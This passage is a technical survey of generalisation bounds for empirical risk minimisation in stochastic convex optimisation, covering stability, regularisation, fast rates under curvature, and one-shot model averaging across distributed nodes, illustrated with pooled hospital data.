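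For an ERM, though, the direction has to be missing from every example. Feldman makes this more likely by including each direction in an example with only a small probability 2ε, which lowers the excess risk of a missing direction to ε. The chance that all N examples miss a given direction is then about exp(−2εN), and at least one of the 2^(d/6) directions is likely to be missing as long as N is below about d/ε. The worst ERM therefore has excess risk at least of order d/N. Feldman shows that the problem persists for smooth losses and for losses that a computer can evaluate quickly. If the losses are bounded but can be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail with just two parameters and any number of examples.

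### What every ERM achieves

The proven bounds for the worst ERM left a large range between d/N + 1/√N and √(d/N). Zhang, Yang and Jin (2017), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reached the lower end for smooth, non-negative losses, and Carmon and colleagues did so for all convex Lipschitz losses, up to a logarithm. Their proof looks at how far the loss on one example rises above its tangent at the best model w⋆:

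D_z(w) = ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w⋆, z) − ∇ℓ(w⋆, z)·(w − w⋆)

The quantity D_z(w) is a Bregman divergence, which is never negative because a convex function never lies below its tangents. If the slope, the radius of the ball and the size of the loss are all at most 1, D_z(w) is at most 4. If w⋆ lies inside the ball, the mean gradient at w⋆ is zero, so the mean of D_z(w) over new examples equals the excess risk F(w) − F(w⋆).

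The excess risk of w is thus the mean of D_z(w), which lies between 0 and 4. If that mean is small, D_z(w) is usually close to zero and has a small variance. Suppose w has an excess risk of 2ε. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, shows that the average of D_z(w) over N examples falls below ε with probability at most exp(−cεN) for some constant c. Hoeffding's inequality would give only exp(−cε²N). A union bound over a grid of about (1/ε)^d models then requires N of order (d/ε)·ln(1/ε) instead of (d/ε²)·ln(1/ε).

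The empirical risks differ from these averages by a linear term:

F̂(w) − F̂(w⋆) = (average of D_z(w) over the data) + ∇F̂(w⋆)·(w − w⋆)

The gradient in the last term is evaluated at w⋆, which doesn't depend on the data. This gradient is an average of N independent vectors with mean zero and length at most 1, so its typical length is at most 1/√N in any number of dimensions. A model whose excess risk is well above both d/N and 1/√N will therefore have a higher empirical risk than w⋆, and so can't be an ERM. If w⋆ lies on the edge of the ball, the mean gradient may not be zero, and Carmon and colleagues treat that case separately.

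Mean estimation is the simplest example of the split. For the loss ½‖w − z‖², the Bregman divergence is ½‖w − μ‖² for every z, which isn't random. All the sampling error is in the linear term, so the dimension doesn't need a separate term.

*Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) compares the requirements for convex losses. The last two columns of the table below apply them to d = 1,000 parameters and nodes with m = 1,000 examples each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

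| What has to succeed | Examples needed for error ε | Error with N examples | One node | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | √(d/N) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Every ERM | d/ε + 1/ε² | d/N + 1/√N | 1.03 | 0.013 |
| The best method | 1/ε² | 1/√N | 0.03 | 0.003 |

For a loss of size at most 1, the ERM bound for one node is vacuous. For 100 nodes it is about 0.01 + 0.003 = 0.013, because pooling divides the 1/√N term by √n = 10 and the dimension term by n = 100. While the dimension term dominates, each doubling of the number of nodes nearly halves the bound. Once N passes d² (here at 1,000 nodes), the 1/√N term dominates and the bound falls at the rate 1/√(nm).

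These figures show how the error scales, not how large it is. The theorem of Carmon and colleagues guarantees an excess risk of at most 40ε, with probability ¾, when N is at least 3d·ln(40/ε)/ε + 40/ε². Taken literally with d = 1,000, it needs about 950,000 examples to guarantee an excess risk of even 1.

The results in the lower two rows depend on convexity. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the losses can be any functions of bounded slope on the ball, every method needs on the order of d/ε² examples in the worst case, and ERM does as well as any other method. The error then still falls as 1/√n as nodes are added, but it has an extra factor of √d.

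### Problems on which all ERMs fail

In Feldman's example, the perfect model w = 0 is also an ERM, so a lucky tie-break would avoid the failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already modified their own example so that the only ERM is bad, but it still needed exponentially many parameters, and models extremely close to the minimum could still be good. Feldman left open whether all ERMs can fail when d is only proportional to N.

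Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show that the rate can fail when the model is chosen from the same data. For every sample size N, they construct a convex problem with d = 6N parameters and slope at most 1 on which, with probability at least ½, the empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is unique and its excess risk stays above a fixed constant. The excess risk also stays above a fixed constant for every model whose empirical risk is within order N^(−3/2) of the minimum. The construction needs 6,000 parameters for a hospital with 1,000 records, and 600,000 for 100 such hospitals that pool their data.

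On these problems, more computation makes the result worse. Gradient descent overfits if it runs long enough to come within N^(−3/2) of the minimum, while methods that stay further from the minimum succeed with the same data.

Burla and Livni prove that bad problems exist but, as they point out, not that they are common. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a reason why ordinary prediction tasks, such as fitting a risk score, are mostly unaffected. For the loss to be convex in w both for patients with the injury and for patients without it, the predicted score essentially has to be both convex and concave in w, which only linear functions are. Convex prediction problems therefore usually use linear predictors, for which the bound 2LB/√N holds in any dimension. The dimension term matters for other kinds of task, such as the typical profile with missing tests.

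### Regularisation removes the dimension

For general convex losses, a simple remedy is to add the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the pooled empirical risk and minimise the sum. The minimiser ŵ_λ is called the regularised ERM. In the example with the missing tests, a value t on a test that no patient had does not change the empirical risk but adds λt²/2 to the penalised risk, so that value is 0 in ŵ_λ.

The general proof uses the stability of the learning algorithm instead of uniform convergence. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) suggests studying the algorithm the learner uses rather than the largest gap over all models, many of which the algorithm may never reach. It calls an algorithm uniformly stable if removing any one training example changes its loss on any other example by at most a small amount β. This approach can work better for algorithms such as a nearest-neighbour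 rule, which predicts from the most similar past patients. The rules it can produce are so varied that uniform convergence fails, but each record affects only the predictions for similar patients.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the version in which a fresh example replaces the old one. The argument for the regularised ERM runs as follows.

1. Let Φ be the penalised objective on the original data, and let ŵ′ be the minimiser after one example has changed. Since Φ is λ-strongly convex and ŵ_λ minimises it, Φ(ŵ′) exceeds Φ(ŵ_λ) by at least λr²/2, where r is the distance between the two models.
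2. The two objectives differ in only one of the N losses, and ŵ′ minimises the changed one. So Φ(ŵ′) exceeds Φ(ŵ_λ) by at most 2Lr/N.
3. Together these give r ≤ 4L/(λN). The loss on any example therefore changes by at most β = 4L²/(λN).
4. The average gap is at most β. A new patient is to ŵ_λ what the replaced patient zₖ is to ŵ′: an example that the training did not use. The average of F(ŵ_λ) − F̂(ŵ_λ) is thus the average difference between the losses of ŵ′ and ŵ_λ on zₖ, which step 3 limits to β.

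The penalised objective is no higher at ŵ_λ than at w⋆, where the penalty is at most λB²/2. Adding the gap gives

E F(ŵ_λ) − F(w⋆) ≤ λB²/2 + 4L²/(λN)

A large λ keeps the model stable but pulls it away from w⋆, and a small λ does the opposite. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at λ = 2√2·L/(B√N), and there it is

2√2·LB/√N ≈ 2.8·LB/√(nm)

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. With L = B = 1 and constants included, it is 0.089 for a single node with 1,000 examples and 0.0089 for 100 such nodes together. These bounds hold on average over draws of the data. For a guarantee that holds with probability 95%, the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gives 0.057 for the 100 nodes. Its 1/√δ dependence on the failure probability δ is much worse than the √(ln(1/δ)) in the bound for linear predictors, and they suspected that this was due to their proof rather than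 the method.

A penalty can prevent the failure here, but a limit on the length of w can't. For linear predictors, a smaller B directly reduces the gap, but in the missing-test problem with infinitely many tests, the gap fails to vanish on every ball, however small. No single radius works for all data either, because it would have to shrink to 0 if all results are 0, and be 1 if every patient's result on one test is 1 and all others are 0. The kind of penalty also matters. Feldman shows that a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, often used to get models with few non-zero weights, doesn't prevent the failure.

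The best λ depends on the total number of examples, not the number at each node. Hospitals that train together should use a λ that is √n times smaller than the one each would use alone. If the 100 hospitals keep the local value of 0.089, the stability term falls to 0.0004 but λB²/2 stays at 0.045, so the bound on the excess risk is five times as large as it would be with the best λ. Adding more hospitals would hardly reduce the bound.

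Choosing λ too small can also increase the error. Burla and Livni show that for losses with curvature λ between N^(−3/2) and N^(−1/2), the ERM's excess risk can be at least of order 1/(λN^(3/2)), which is worse than 1/√N when λ is below 1/N. At λ = N^(−5/4), for instance, the error can be of order N^(−1/4). For 100,000 examples, that is 0.056, compared with 0.003 for 1/√N. For λ between 1/N and 1/√N, their lower bound and the upper bound of order 1/(λN) don't determine how small the penalty can be without losing the 1/√N rate.

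## When is the error smaller than 1/√(nm)?

With N = nm examples in total, the error bounds for general convex losses fall no faster than 1/√N. Other work reports errors of order 1/N on problems that look no harder. For example, in *Improved Information Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Distributed and Federated Learning*, Barnes, Dytso and Poor (2022) consider n nodes that each estimate the mean of a normal distribution from m examples and then average their estimates. For the average generalisation gap on this problem, an older bound gives 1/√(nm), their bound gives 1/(n√m), and the exact value is of order 1/(nm). Some of the disagreement arises because the bounds are loose, but the exact errors also fall at different rates, depending on which error one measures.

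### Every error in the running example

Estimating a mean with the loss ½‖w − z‖² is simple enough that we can compute all of them. Let V = E‖z − μ‖² be the total variance of the data around the true mean μ, which was 8 for the hospital stays.

The pooled ERM z̄ is an average of N independent examples, so its mean squared distance from μ is V/N, and its typical distance is √(V/N). The excess risk is half the squared distance, so it averages V/(2N).

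For the training risk, expanding the square gives F̂(μ) = F̂(z̄) + ½‖z̄ − μ‖². The best model μ does not depend on the sample, so F̂(μ) has mean V/2 and F̂(z̄) has mean V/2 − V/(2N). On average, the risk of the ERM z̄ is V/(2N) lower than that of μ on the training data and V/(2N) higher on new data, so its average gap is V/N.

On a particular dataset the gap is

F(z̄) − F̂(z̄) = ‖z̄ − μ‖² + [F(μ) − F̂(μ)]

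For the six hospital stays this was 0.25 + 1.42 = 1.67. The bracket is the sampling error at a fixed model, so it vanishes from the average gap but not from the gap that the nodes actually face. If the stays follow a normal distribution, the bracket has standard deviation V/√(2N). With V = 8 and m = 1,000:

| Error | Size | One node | 100 nodes | Pooling divides it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk of the ERM, on average | V/(2N) | 0.004 | 0.00004 | n |
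| Gap of the ERM, on average | V/N | 0.008 | 0.00008 | n |
| Distance of the ERM from μ, typically | √(V/N) | 0.089 | 0.0089 | √n |
| Deviation at the fixed model μ, typically | V/√(2N) | 0.18 | 0.018 | √n |

On one hospital's data, the gap is typically about 0.18 in size, 22 times its average, and it is negative almost half the time. A bound on the average gap can therefore be of order 1/(nm), while a bound that holds with 95% probability must be of order 1/√(nm). Barnes and colleagues leave out the ½ in the loss, so their exact value is 2V/(nm), twice the value above.

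No training method can remove the 1/√N from a high-probability bound on the gap. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, prove that if the loss lies between 0 and M and replacing one example changes the trained model's loss by at most β, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most of order

β·ln(1/δ) + M·√(ln(1/δ)/N)

They also show that no better general bound is possible. The algorithm's stability affects only the left-hand term. The other term is ordinary sampling error, which remains even if the algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same model.

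Their stability term is much smaller than the one in Bousquet and Elisseeff's original bound, which was of order β√(N·ln(1/δ)). The regularised ERM with the best penalty has β of order 1/√N, so the original bound did not shrink as N grew, while the new one falls as 1/√N.

### Why curvature speeds up the excess risk

The excess risk can escape the sampling error because it compares two models. Both are tested on the same examples, so most of the noise cancels. In the running example with a single parameter, the difference between the losses of w and μ on an example z is

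½(w − z)² − ½(μ − z)² = ½(w − μ)² − (w − μ)(z − μ)

Only the last product is random, and it shrinks as w approaches μ. For a model 0.089 away from μ, the average difference in loss over one hospital's 1,000 records has a standard deviation of 0.008, compared with 0.18 for the average loss of either model.

The same reasoning works for any loss with slope at most L whose population risk has curvature at least λ.

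1. Take a model w at distance r from the best model w⋆. The two losses differ by at most Lr on any example, so the noise in comparing the models over N examples is at most about Lr/√N.
2. The ERM can be w only if this noise hides the excess risk of w, which must therefore be at most about Lr/√N.
3. Near its minimum, the risk grows with the square of the distance: the excess risk of w is at least λr²/2.
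4. Steps 2 and 3 together give r ≤ 2L/(λ√N). Putting this back into step 2 bounds the excess risk by 2L²/(λN).

The parameter error still falls only as 1/√N, and squaring it gives the faster rate. Without curvature, step 3 doesn't hold, so the ERM can be as far from w⋆ as the set of allowed models permits, and the excess risk can be of order LB/√N, where B bounds the length of w. The linear loss in the two-coin problem has no curvature, so its lower bound of 0.1·LR/√N doesn't contradict the faster rate.

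The argument is only a sketch, because it treats each w separately while the ERM chooses among all of them. The stability proof for regularised ERM accounts for this choice. If every loss is λ-strongly convex, the proof works without the penalty and bounds the expected excess risk of the plain ERM by 4L²/(λN).

A guarantee for a single dataset took longer to prove. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that the excess risk is at most 4L²/(δλN) with probability at least 1 − δ, which at 95% confidence is 20 times the bound on the average. They asked whether the factor 1/δ could be replaced by ln(1/δ), which is about 3 at the same confidence. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) proved that it could, but with an extra factor of ln N, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 examples. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor, so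 the excess risk is of order L²·ln(1/δ)/(λN) in any number of dimensions.

The nodes also have to train more precisely to reach this rate. If they stop when the pooled empirical risk is still ε above its minimum, the model is within √(2ε/λ) of the ERM because of the curvature, and this distance can raise its loss by as much as L√(2ε/λ). To keep this bound within L²/(λN), ε must be at most L²/(2λN²). Linear predictors with a strongly convex penalty can tolerate a much larger error. *Fast Rates for Regularized Objectives* (Sridharan, Srebro and Shalev-Shwartz) shows that an optimisation error of order L²/(λN) in the penalised objective preserves the 1/N rate.

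The error can also be smaller than 1/√(nm) without curvature. Steps 1 and 3 matter because they limit the variance of the loss difference to a constant c times the excess risk E, a property called the Bernstein condition. Here c = 2L²/λ. The noise in the comparison is then at most √(cE/N), which can be as large as E only if E ≤ c/N. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) connects the condition with others that give fast rates. One of its examples, which needs no curvature, is classification with bounded losses where no case is close to a 50:50 call.

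Rates between 1/√N and 1/N are also possible. If the variance is at most c·E^β for some β between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives E ≤ (c/N)^(1/(2−β)). Any bounded loss satisfies this with β = 0, which gives the 1/√N rate, and β = ½ gives N^(−2/3).

Wu and colleagues also explain why the older bound on the average gap was too large for mean estimation. That bound multiplies the information the trained model carries about each example by the spread of the loss, and that spread stays constant as N grows. Using the spread of the loss difference instead, the same formula gives 2√2·V/(N − 1) for the loss without the ½, close to the exact 2V/N.

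### Smooth losses and a small minimum risk

The bound L²/(λN) uses L, the largest slope the loss can have. But the ERM differs from w⋆ because of noise in the gradients at w⋆, which may be much smaller than L.

Suppose that the loss is non-negative and its gradient changes at a rate of at most H. At a point where the gradient is g, a step downhill of length ‖g‖/H lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2H). The loss can't fall below zero, so it must have been at least ‖g‖²/(2H) before the step. The mean squared gradient at w⋆ is then at most 2HF⋆, where F⋆ is the lowest population risk. Averaging over N examples divides this by N, and a leftover gradient g adds about ‖g‖²/(2λ) to the excess risk. This gives about κF⋆/N, where κ = H/λ is the condition number. In the running example, H = λ = 1 and F⋆ = V/2, so κF⋆/N is V/(2N), which is exactly the average excess risk.

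Zhang and colleagues turn this into guarantees for the ERM that hold with high probability. Their losses are convex, smooth and non-negative, the population risk is Lipschitz, and the models have d parameters and bounded length. Up to logarithms:

| Further condition | Excess risk of the ERM |
|---|---|
| None | d/N + √(F⋆/N) |
| Population risk λ-strongly convex | d/N + κF⋆/N |
| The same, and N at least of order κd | 1/(λN²) + κF⋆/N |

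The term 1/(λN²) allows for rare examples with an unusually large gradient at w⋆. The bound is of order 1/N² if F⋆ is at most of order 1/N. For linear predictors, N only has to exceed order κ², whatever the dimension. *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (Zhu, Li and Liu, 2024) uses stability to prove dimension-free 1/N² bounds for the ERM and two gradient methods, under strong convexity, smoothness and bounded slope.

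The condition on F⋆ is hard to meet, and gets harder as more nodes join. One hospital with 1,000 records would need a best possible model with a risk of about 0.001, and 100 such hospitals would need 0.00001. For the logistic loss, a risk of 0.001 means giving every patient's actual outcome a probability of about 99.9%, and no score predicts kidney injury that well. On any fixed problem with F⋆ above zero, κF⋆/N becomes the larger term as N grows, so the 1/N² rate cannot last. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen confirm that without a limit on the noise, this rate fails even for smooth, strongly convex losses and exact minimisation.

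### Why the gain often vanishes

A fast rate of 1/(λN) is useful only if λ doesn't shrink as the data grow. In prediction problems, the curvature λ has to come from the data or from a penalty, and both have drawbacks.

A linear predictor's loss on one patient is flat in every direction that doesn't change that patient's score. The average loss over many patients can still curve in every direction, because their inputs point in different directions. For the squared loss, the curvature in a given direction is the mean square of the inputs along it. If the inputs have length at most X, these mean squares add up to at most X² over d perpendicular directions, so the smallest curvature, λ, is at most X²/d. The bound L²/(λN) is then at least L²d/(X²N), which grows with the number of parameters, d. Sridharan and colleagues therefore expect the fast rate on the loss itself only in low dimensions.

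The curvature of the logistic loss has no positive lower bound, but the average loss over the data may still be well curved near the best model. *Characterization of Excess Risk for Locally Strongly Convex Population Risk* (2020) shows that this local curvature is enough for a 1/N rate, although the dependence on λ worsens from 1/λ to 1/λ⁴.

A penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² guarantees a curvature of λ, but the best λ is itself of order 1/√N. Then

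L²/(λN) is of order L²/(N·(1/√N)) = L²/√N

and the fast rate is gone. With L = B = 1 and 100,000 examples, the best λ is 0.0089, and the bound 4L²/(λN) is 0.0045. If the loss had a natural curvature of 1, the bound would be 0.00004. Shamir and colleagues note that practitioners sometimes choose λ as small as 1/N, at which point 1/(λN) no longer falls at all.

Keeping λ fixed does not help either, because it speeds up convergence to the minimum of the penalised risk, which isn't a minimum of the plain loss. Sridharan and colleagues demonstrate this with a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a penalty, on artificial data with 300 inputs and λ = 0.8. The penalised risk approached its minimum at a rate of roughly 1/N, but the plain loss approached its value at that minimum at only about 1/√N. The rates differ because the plain loss still slopes at that point. At a distance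 r from the minimum, the penalised risk is higher by an amount of order r², but the plain loss can differ by an amount of order r, and r is about 1/√N.

### What this means for n nodes

Pooling the data of n nodes divides the excess risk by n in the fast regime and by √n in the slow regime. For 100 hospitals, these factors are 100 and 10.

Pooling the nodes' data can also move a problem from one regime to the other. For a linear predictor trained on N examples, the excess risk is at most of order LB/√N and, if the population risk has curvature λ, also at most of order L²/(λN). The second bound is smaller when N exceeds L²/(λ²B²), which is 10,000 for L = B = 1 and λ = 0.01. One hospital with 1,000 records is below this threshold and has a bound of 0.032, ignoring constants. The 100 hospitals together are above it and have a bound of 0.001. Pooling therefore improves the bound by a factor of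 32, which is between √n = 10 and n = 100.

Low training error can produce a similar change without any curvature. For losses between 0 and 1, *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) derives a bound on the gap of order 1/√n + 1/√(nm), which improves to 1/n + 1/(nm) when the average empirical risk is small enough. The terms without m appear because the bound also covers nodes that took no part in training, and more examples per node cannot reduce them.

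Pooling can cut the excess risk by a large factor and still reduce the total risk only slightly. In the hospital-stay example, the best possible model has a risk of 4. A hospital that trains on its own 1,000 records has an average risk of 4.004, and 100 such hospitals together reach 4.00004. Pooling removes 99% of the excess risk but only 0.1% of the total risk.

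## What does a node lose by training alone, and how much does averaging the finished models recover?

A hospital that trains alone on its 1,000 records gains nothing from the other 99 hospitals. Its local ERM ŵᵢ depends only on its own m examples, so its excess risk is of order 1/√m in general and 1/m with curvature. This section assumes i.i.d. data; nodes whose data come from different distributions can have good reasons to train alone.

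### Many nodes that each work alone

If n nodes train separately, the average of their test losses, (1/n) Σᵢ F(ŵᵢ), has the same expected value for 5 nodes as for 5,000, because every term has the same expected value. Adding nodes only makes the average fluctuate less, so it measures the excess risk of training alone more precisely without reducing it. In the hospital-stay example with m = 1,000 and a true variance of 8, a hospital's excess risk averages 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.0057 across hospitals. The average over 100 hospitals has the same expected value, but its standard deviation is only 0.0006.

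The largest error among the n nodes grows with n, roughly as √(2 ln n) when the errors are normal. Each hospital's sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.089 around the true mean. The hospital furthest off typically misses the true mean by 2.7 standard deviations among 100 hospitals, and by 4.0 among 10,000. The excess risk here is half the squared error, so for the worst of 100 hospitals it is about 0.029, seven times the average.

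The same slow growth appears in guarantees. Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Golestani (2019), in *Order Optimal One-Shot Distributed Learning*, study smooth convex losses whose population risk has curvature λ. They prove that a node's model lies further than α/√m from w⋆ with probability at most d·exp(−α²λ²/d), where d is the number of parameters. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ all n local models lie within

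√( d·ln(nd/δ) / m ) / λ

of w⋆. The number of nodes enters only through the square root of a logarithm. Without curvature, the sampling margin for linear predictors behaves in the same way. For a loss with range c, it is 1.22c/√m for one hospital at 95% confidence and 1.95c/√m for all 100 at once.

### What convexity guarantees

The cheapest way to cooperate is one-shot averaging, which returns w̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ ŵᵢ. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality guarantees that

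F(w̄) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ F(ŵᵢ)

because a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The averaged model is therefore never worse than the average node, whatever the data and however badly the nodes trained.

For a quadratic risk we can say exactly how much better it is. With the loss ½‖w − z‖²,

(1/n) Σᵢ F(ŵᵢ) − F(w̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ ½‖ŵᵢ − w̄‖²

so the gain is half the mean squared distance of the local models from their average. Nodes that disagree a lot gain a lot. In the line-fitting problem with two nodes, the pooled empirical risk was 2.25 at one node's model and 0.25 at the other's, which averages to 1.25, and 0.625 at the average of the two models. That is half the average node's risk, but more than twice the better node's. Jensen's inequality compares w̄ with the average node only, and the nodes usually don't know which of them is the best.

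The inequality also gives no rate. If all nodes make the same mistake, their models agree, so the right-hand side of the identity is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error. The gain from averaging depends on how much of a node's error the other nodes share.

### Variance averages out and bias does not

Take a single parameter. Let b be the bias of a local model, the mean of ŵᵢ − w⋆ over draws of the data, and let v be its variance. The n local models come from separate data, so their errors are independent. When we expand the square of the average error, each of the n squared errors has mean v + b². Each of the n(n − 1) cross terms is a product of two independent errors, and its mean is b². Hence

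E(w̄ − w⋆)² = (1/n²)·[ n(v + b²) + n(n − 1)b² ] = v/n + b²

In the variance of an average loss, the cross terms vanished because every error had mean zero. Here the errors have a nonzero mean, so the cross terms do not vanish, and a b² term remains that adding nodes does not reduce.

It may seem odd that the local ERM has any bias, since the gradient of the empirical risk at w⋆ is right on average. The reason is that the minimiser is not a linear function of the data. Let g be the slope of node i's empirical risk at w⋆, h the curvature of the population risk there, q the amount by which the node's own curvature differs from h, and t the third derivative of the population risk. The local ERM, at distance u from w⋆, is where the slope is zero:

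0 ≈ g + (h + q)u + ½tu²

To a first approximation u = −g/h, which has mean zero. Putting this back into the two smaller terms adds the correction gq/h² − tg²/(2h³). Both g and q are averages over m examples and have a typical size of order 1/√m, so the correction is of order 1/m. Its mean is not zero in general:

b ≈ (1/m)·[ Cov(ℓ′, ℓ″)/h² − t·Var(ℓ′)/(2h³) ]

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the slope and curvature of the loss on one example at w⋆. A local model is biased if the slope and curvature of the examples go together, or if the risk rises faster on one side of w⋆ than on the other. Neither happens when estimating a mean, which is why one-shot averaging is exact there.

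### A worked example

*One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information* (Tepavčević, Jakovetić and Savić, 2026) gives a least-squares problem in which everything can be calculated. The input Z is 1 or 2 with equal probability, the outcome is Y = Z³, and the nodes fit the line Y ≈ wZ with the loss ½(wZ − Y)². No line of this form passes through both (1, 1) and (2, 8), so the model is misspecified. The best slope is w⋆ = 17/5 = 3.4.

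With one example per node, a node that draws Z = 1 finds w = 1 and a node that draws Z = 2 finds w = 4. The average of many such nodes is 2.5, not 3.4. As in the line-fitting problem, equal weights are wrong because the curvature is four times as high at Z = 2 as at Z = 1.

With m examples per node, the imbalance is smaller but does not disappear. At w⋆, an example with Z = 1 has slope +2.4 and curvature 1, and an example with Z = 2 has slope −2.4 and curvature 4. The covariance of slope and curvature is −3.6, the variance of the slope is 5.76, and the population curvature is 2.5. The bias of each node is therefore about −3.6/(2.5²m) = −0.576/m. The variance of the one-shot average is about 5.76/(2.5²nm) = 0.92/(nm), and pooled training has the same variance. For m = 100, the typical errors in w are:

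| Nodes | One-shot average | Pooled ERM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.0096 |
| 10,000 | 0.0058 | 0.00096 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0058 | 0.000096 |

With 100 nodes, averaging recovers nearly all that a node loses by training alone. With 10,000 nodes, averaging makes the error 16 times smaller than a single node's, while pooling the data makes it 100 times smaller. The excess risk is proportional to the squared error, so the averaged model's excess risk is 37 times that of the pooled ERM. Beyond 10,000 nodes, adding more hardly helps. The squared bias overtakes the variance at n ≈ 2.8m, which is 280 nodes here.

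If the relationship had really been a line with independent noise, the slope and curvature would have been uncorrelated and the bias would have been zero. Squared loss alone therefore does not guarantee an unbiased local model, because the bias also depends on whether the model matches the true relationship.

### How many nodes can average safely

Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, prove a general bound of this form for convex losses with d parameters. Leaving out lower-order terms, and with C a numerical constant, it is

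E‖w̄ − w⋆‖² ≤ 2S/(nm) + (C·S/(λ²m²))·( H²·ln d + K²G²/λ² )

Here S is the mean squared length of a single example's gradient at w⋆ after multiplication by the inverse of the population risk's second-derivative matrix. In the least-squares example S is 0.92. The 1/(nm) term is the variance, and the 1/m² term is the squared bias. H bounds how much the second derivatives vary between examples, K bounds how fast they change with w, and G bounds the size of the gradients. These constants are the many-parameter counterparts of the covariance and the third derivative in the formula for b.

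The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The allowed models form a bounded convex set, and w⋆ lies inside it rather than on its edge.
- The population risk has curvature of at least λ at w⋆. Single examples may have flat losses.
- Near w⋆, the gradients and second derivatives of the loss have bounded eighth moments, which rules out data with very heavy tails.
- Near w⋆, the second derivatives change at a bounded rate.

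Linear and logistic regression meet these conditions if the inputs have enough finite moments and no input variable is an exact linear combination of the others. The factor 2 in the variance term comes from the proof, and any factor above 1 can replace it if the constants in the smaller terms are made larger.

The variance term is the larger one as long as n is at most about m, or equivalently n ≤ √N. One-shot averaging then has an error of order 1/√(nm) in the parameters, after a single exchange of models. The 100 hospitals with 1,000 records each are within this limit. If they solved the least-squares problem above, averaging would raise the squared error by about 4% over pooling. Millions of phones with a few hundred examples each are far outside the limit. The limit on n also falls as the curvature λ gets smaller, because a smaller λ increases the bias term more than the variance term.

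Tepavčević and colleagues show that the limit is real, not an artefact of the proof. If the bias of a local model is of order m^(−α), one-shot averaging matches the order of the pooled error if and only if n is at most of order m^(2α−1). Usually α = 1, so the limit is of order m. Their example with α = 2 is the loss ½(w − X)² + ¼w⁴, where X has mean zero and a skewed distribution. At w⋆ = 0 every example has the same curvature and the third derivative vanishes, so both parts of the 1/m bias are zero and n can be as large as order m³. If the local models are unbiased, as sample means are, n has no limit.

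According to Zhang and colleagues, each node can stop within a squared distance of order 1/(nm)² of its local ERM, which takes about log(nm) passes through its data. If each node makes only a single pass of stochastic gradient descent, their bound becomes 1/(nm) + 1/m^(3/2), which lowers the safe number of nodes to about √m, or 32 for hospitals with 1,000 records. In their simulations with 100,000 examples, averaging stayed close to pooled least squares with up to 128 nodes, while the single-pass version began to deteriorate at a smaller number of nodes.

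### A kink in the slope

Averaging can fail without the assumption on the second derivatives. Zhang and colleagues construct a one-parameter problem whose population risk is w² for negative w and ½w² for positive w. The slope is continuous and the risk is strongly convex, but the curvature jumps from 2 to 1 at the minimum, w⋆ = 0.

A node's sample tilts this curve slightly to one side or the other. A tilt that pushes the minimum to the right moves it about twice as far as an equal tilt that pushes it to the left, because the curve is flatter on the right. Since the tilts are symmetric, the local ERM is too large on average, by about 0.2/√m. The typical error of one node is 0.79/√m, so averaging even infinitely many nodes can reduce the error only by a factor of about 4, and the error of the average keeps the 1/√m rate of a single node.

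### Correcting the bias with a subsample

A bias of the form b/m can be estimated from a node's own data, because a smaller sample has a larger bias in a known proportion. Zhang and colleagues use this in a method that still needs only one exchange:

1. Each node trains on all its m examples, and then again on a random subset that contains a share r of them.
2. It sends both models, and averaging over the nodes gives w̄₁ for the full data and w̄₂ for the subsets.
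3. The final model is (w̄₁ − r·w̄₂)/(1 − r).

Here w̄₁ is the average of models trained on all m examples at each node, and w̄₂ is the average of models trained on a subsample of rm examples at each node. If w̄₁ is off by b/m on average, w̄₂ is off by b/(rm). Multiplying w̄₂ by r makes the two errors equal, so subtracting rw̄₂ from w̄₁ cancels them. Dividing the result by 1 − r restores the scale. If the third derivatives of the loss also change at a bounded rate, the squared error falls to order 1/(nm) + 1/m³, which stays at order 1/(nm) for up to about m² nodes.

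To leading order, the correction multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − r), because the corrected model has the same error as one that ignores the examples in the subset. In the least-squares example with 10,000 nodes, correcting with r = ¼ cuts the error from 0.0058 to roughly 0.0012, compared with 0.00096 for pooled data. If there is no bias to remove, the correction only adds noise, so plain averaging did slightly better in simulations where the linear model was correct.

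Zhang and colleagues then tested both methods on advertising data from soso.com, a Chinese search engine. They predicted whether a user would click on an advertisement, using a logistic regression with 741,725 parameters and 235,582,879 examples. They held out a fifth of the data at a time for testing and split the rest over as many as 128 nodes. With few nodes, both kinds of averaging matched or beat the baselines trained on all the data. As the number of nodes grew, plain averaging got worse, while the corrected version held up much better. With 128 nodes, the corrected average had a lower test loss than two passes of stochastic gradient descent through the full dataset, and with 64 nodes it matched four passes.

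That is a strong result for a single exchange, with two qualifications. The data were too large to compute the pooled ERM, so the comparison is with other approximate solutions. The number of nodes, 128, was also small relative to the 1.5 million examples each held. The task was still hard for averaging because each node had only about two examples per parameter.

### Averaging when nodes have little data

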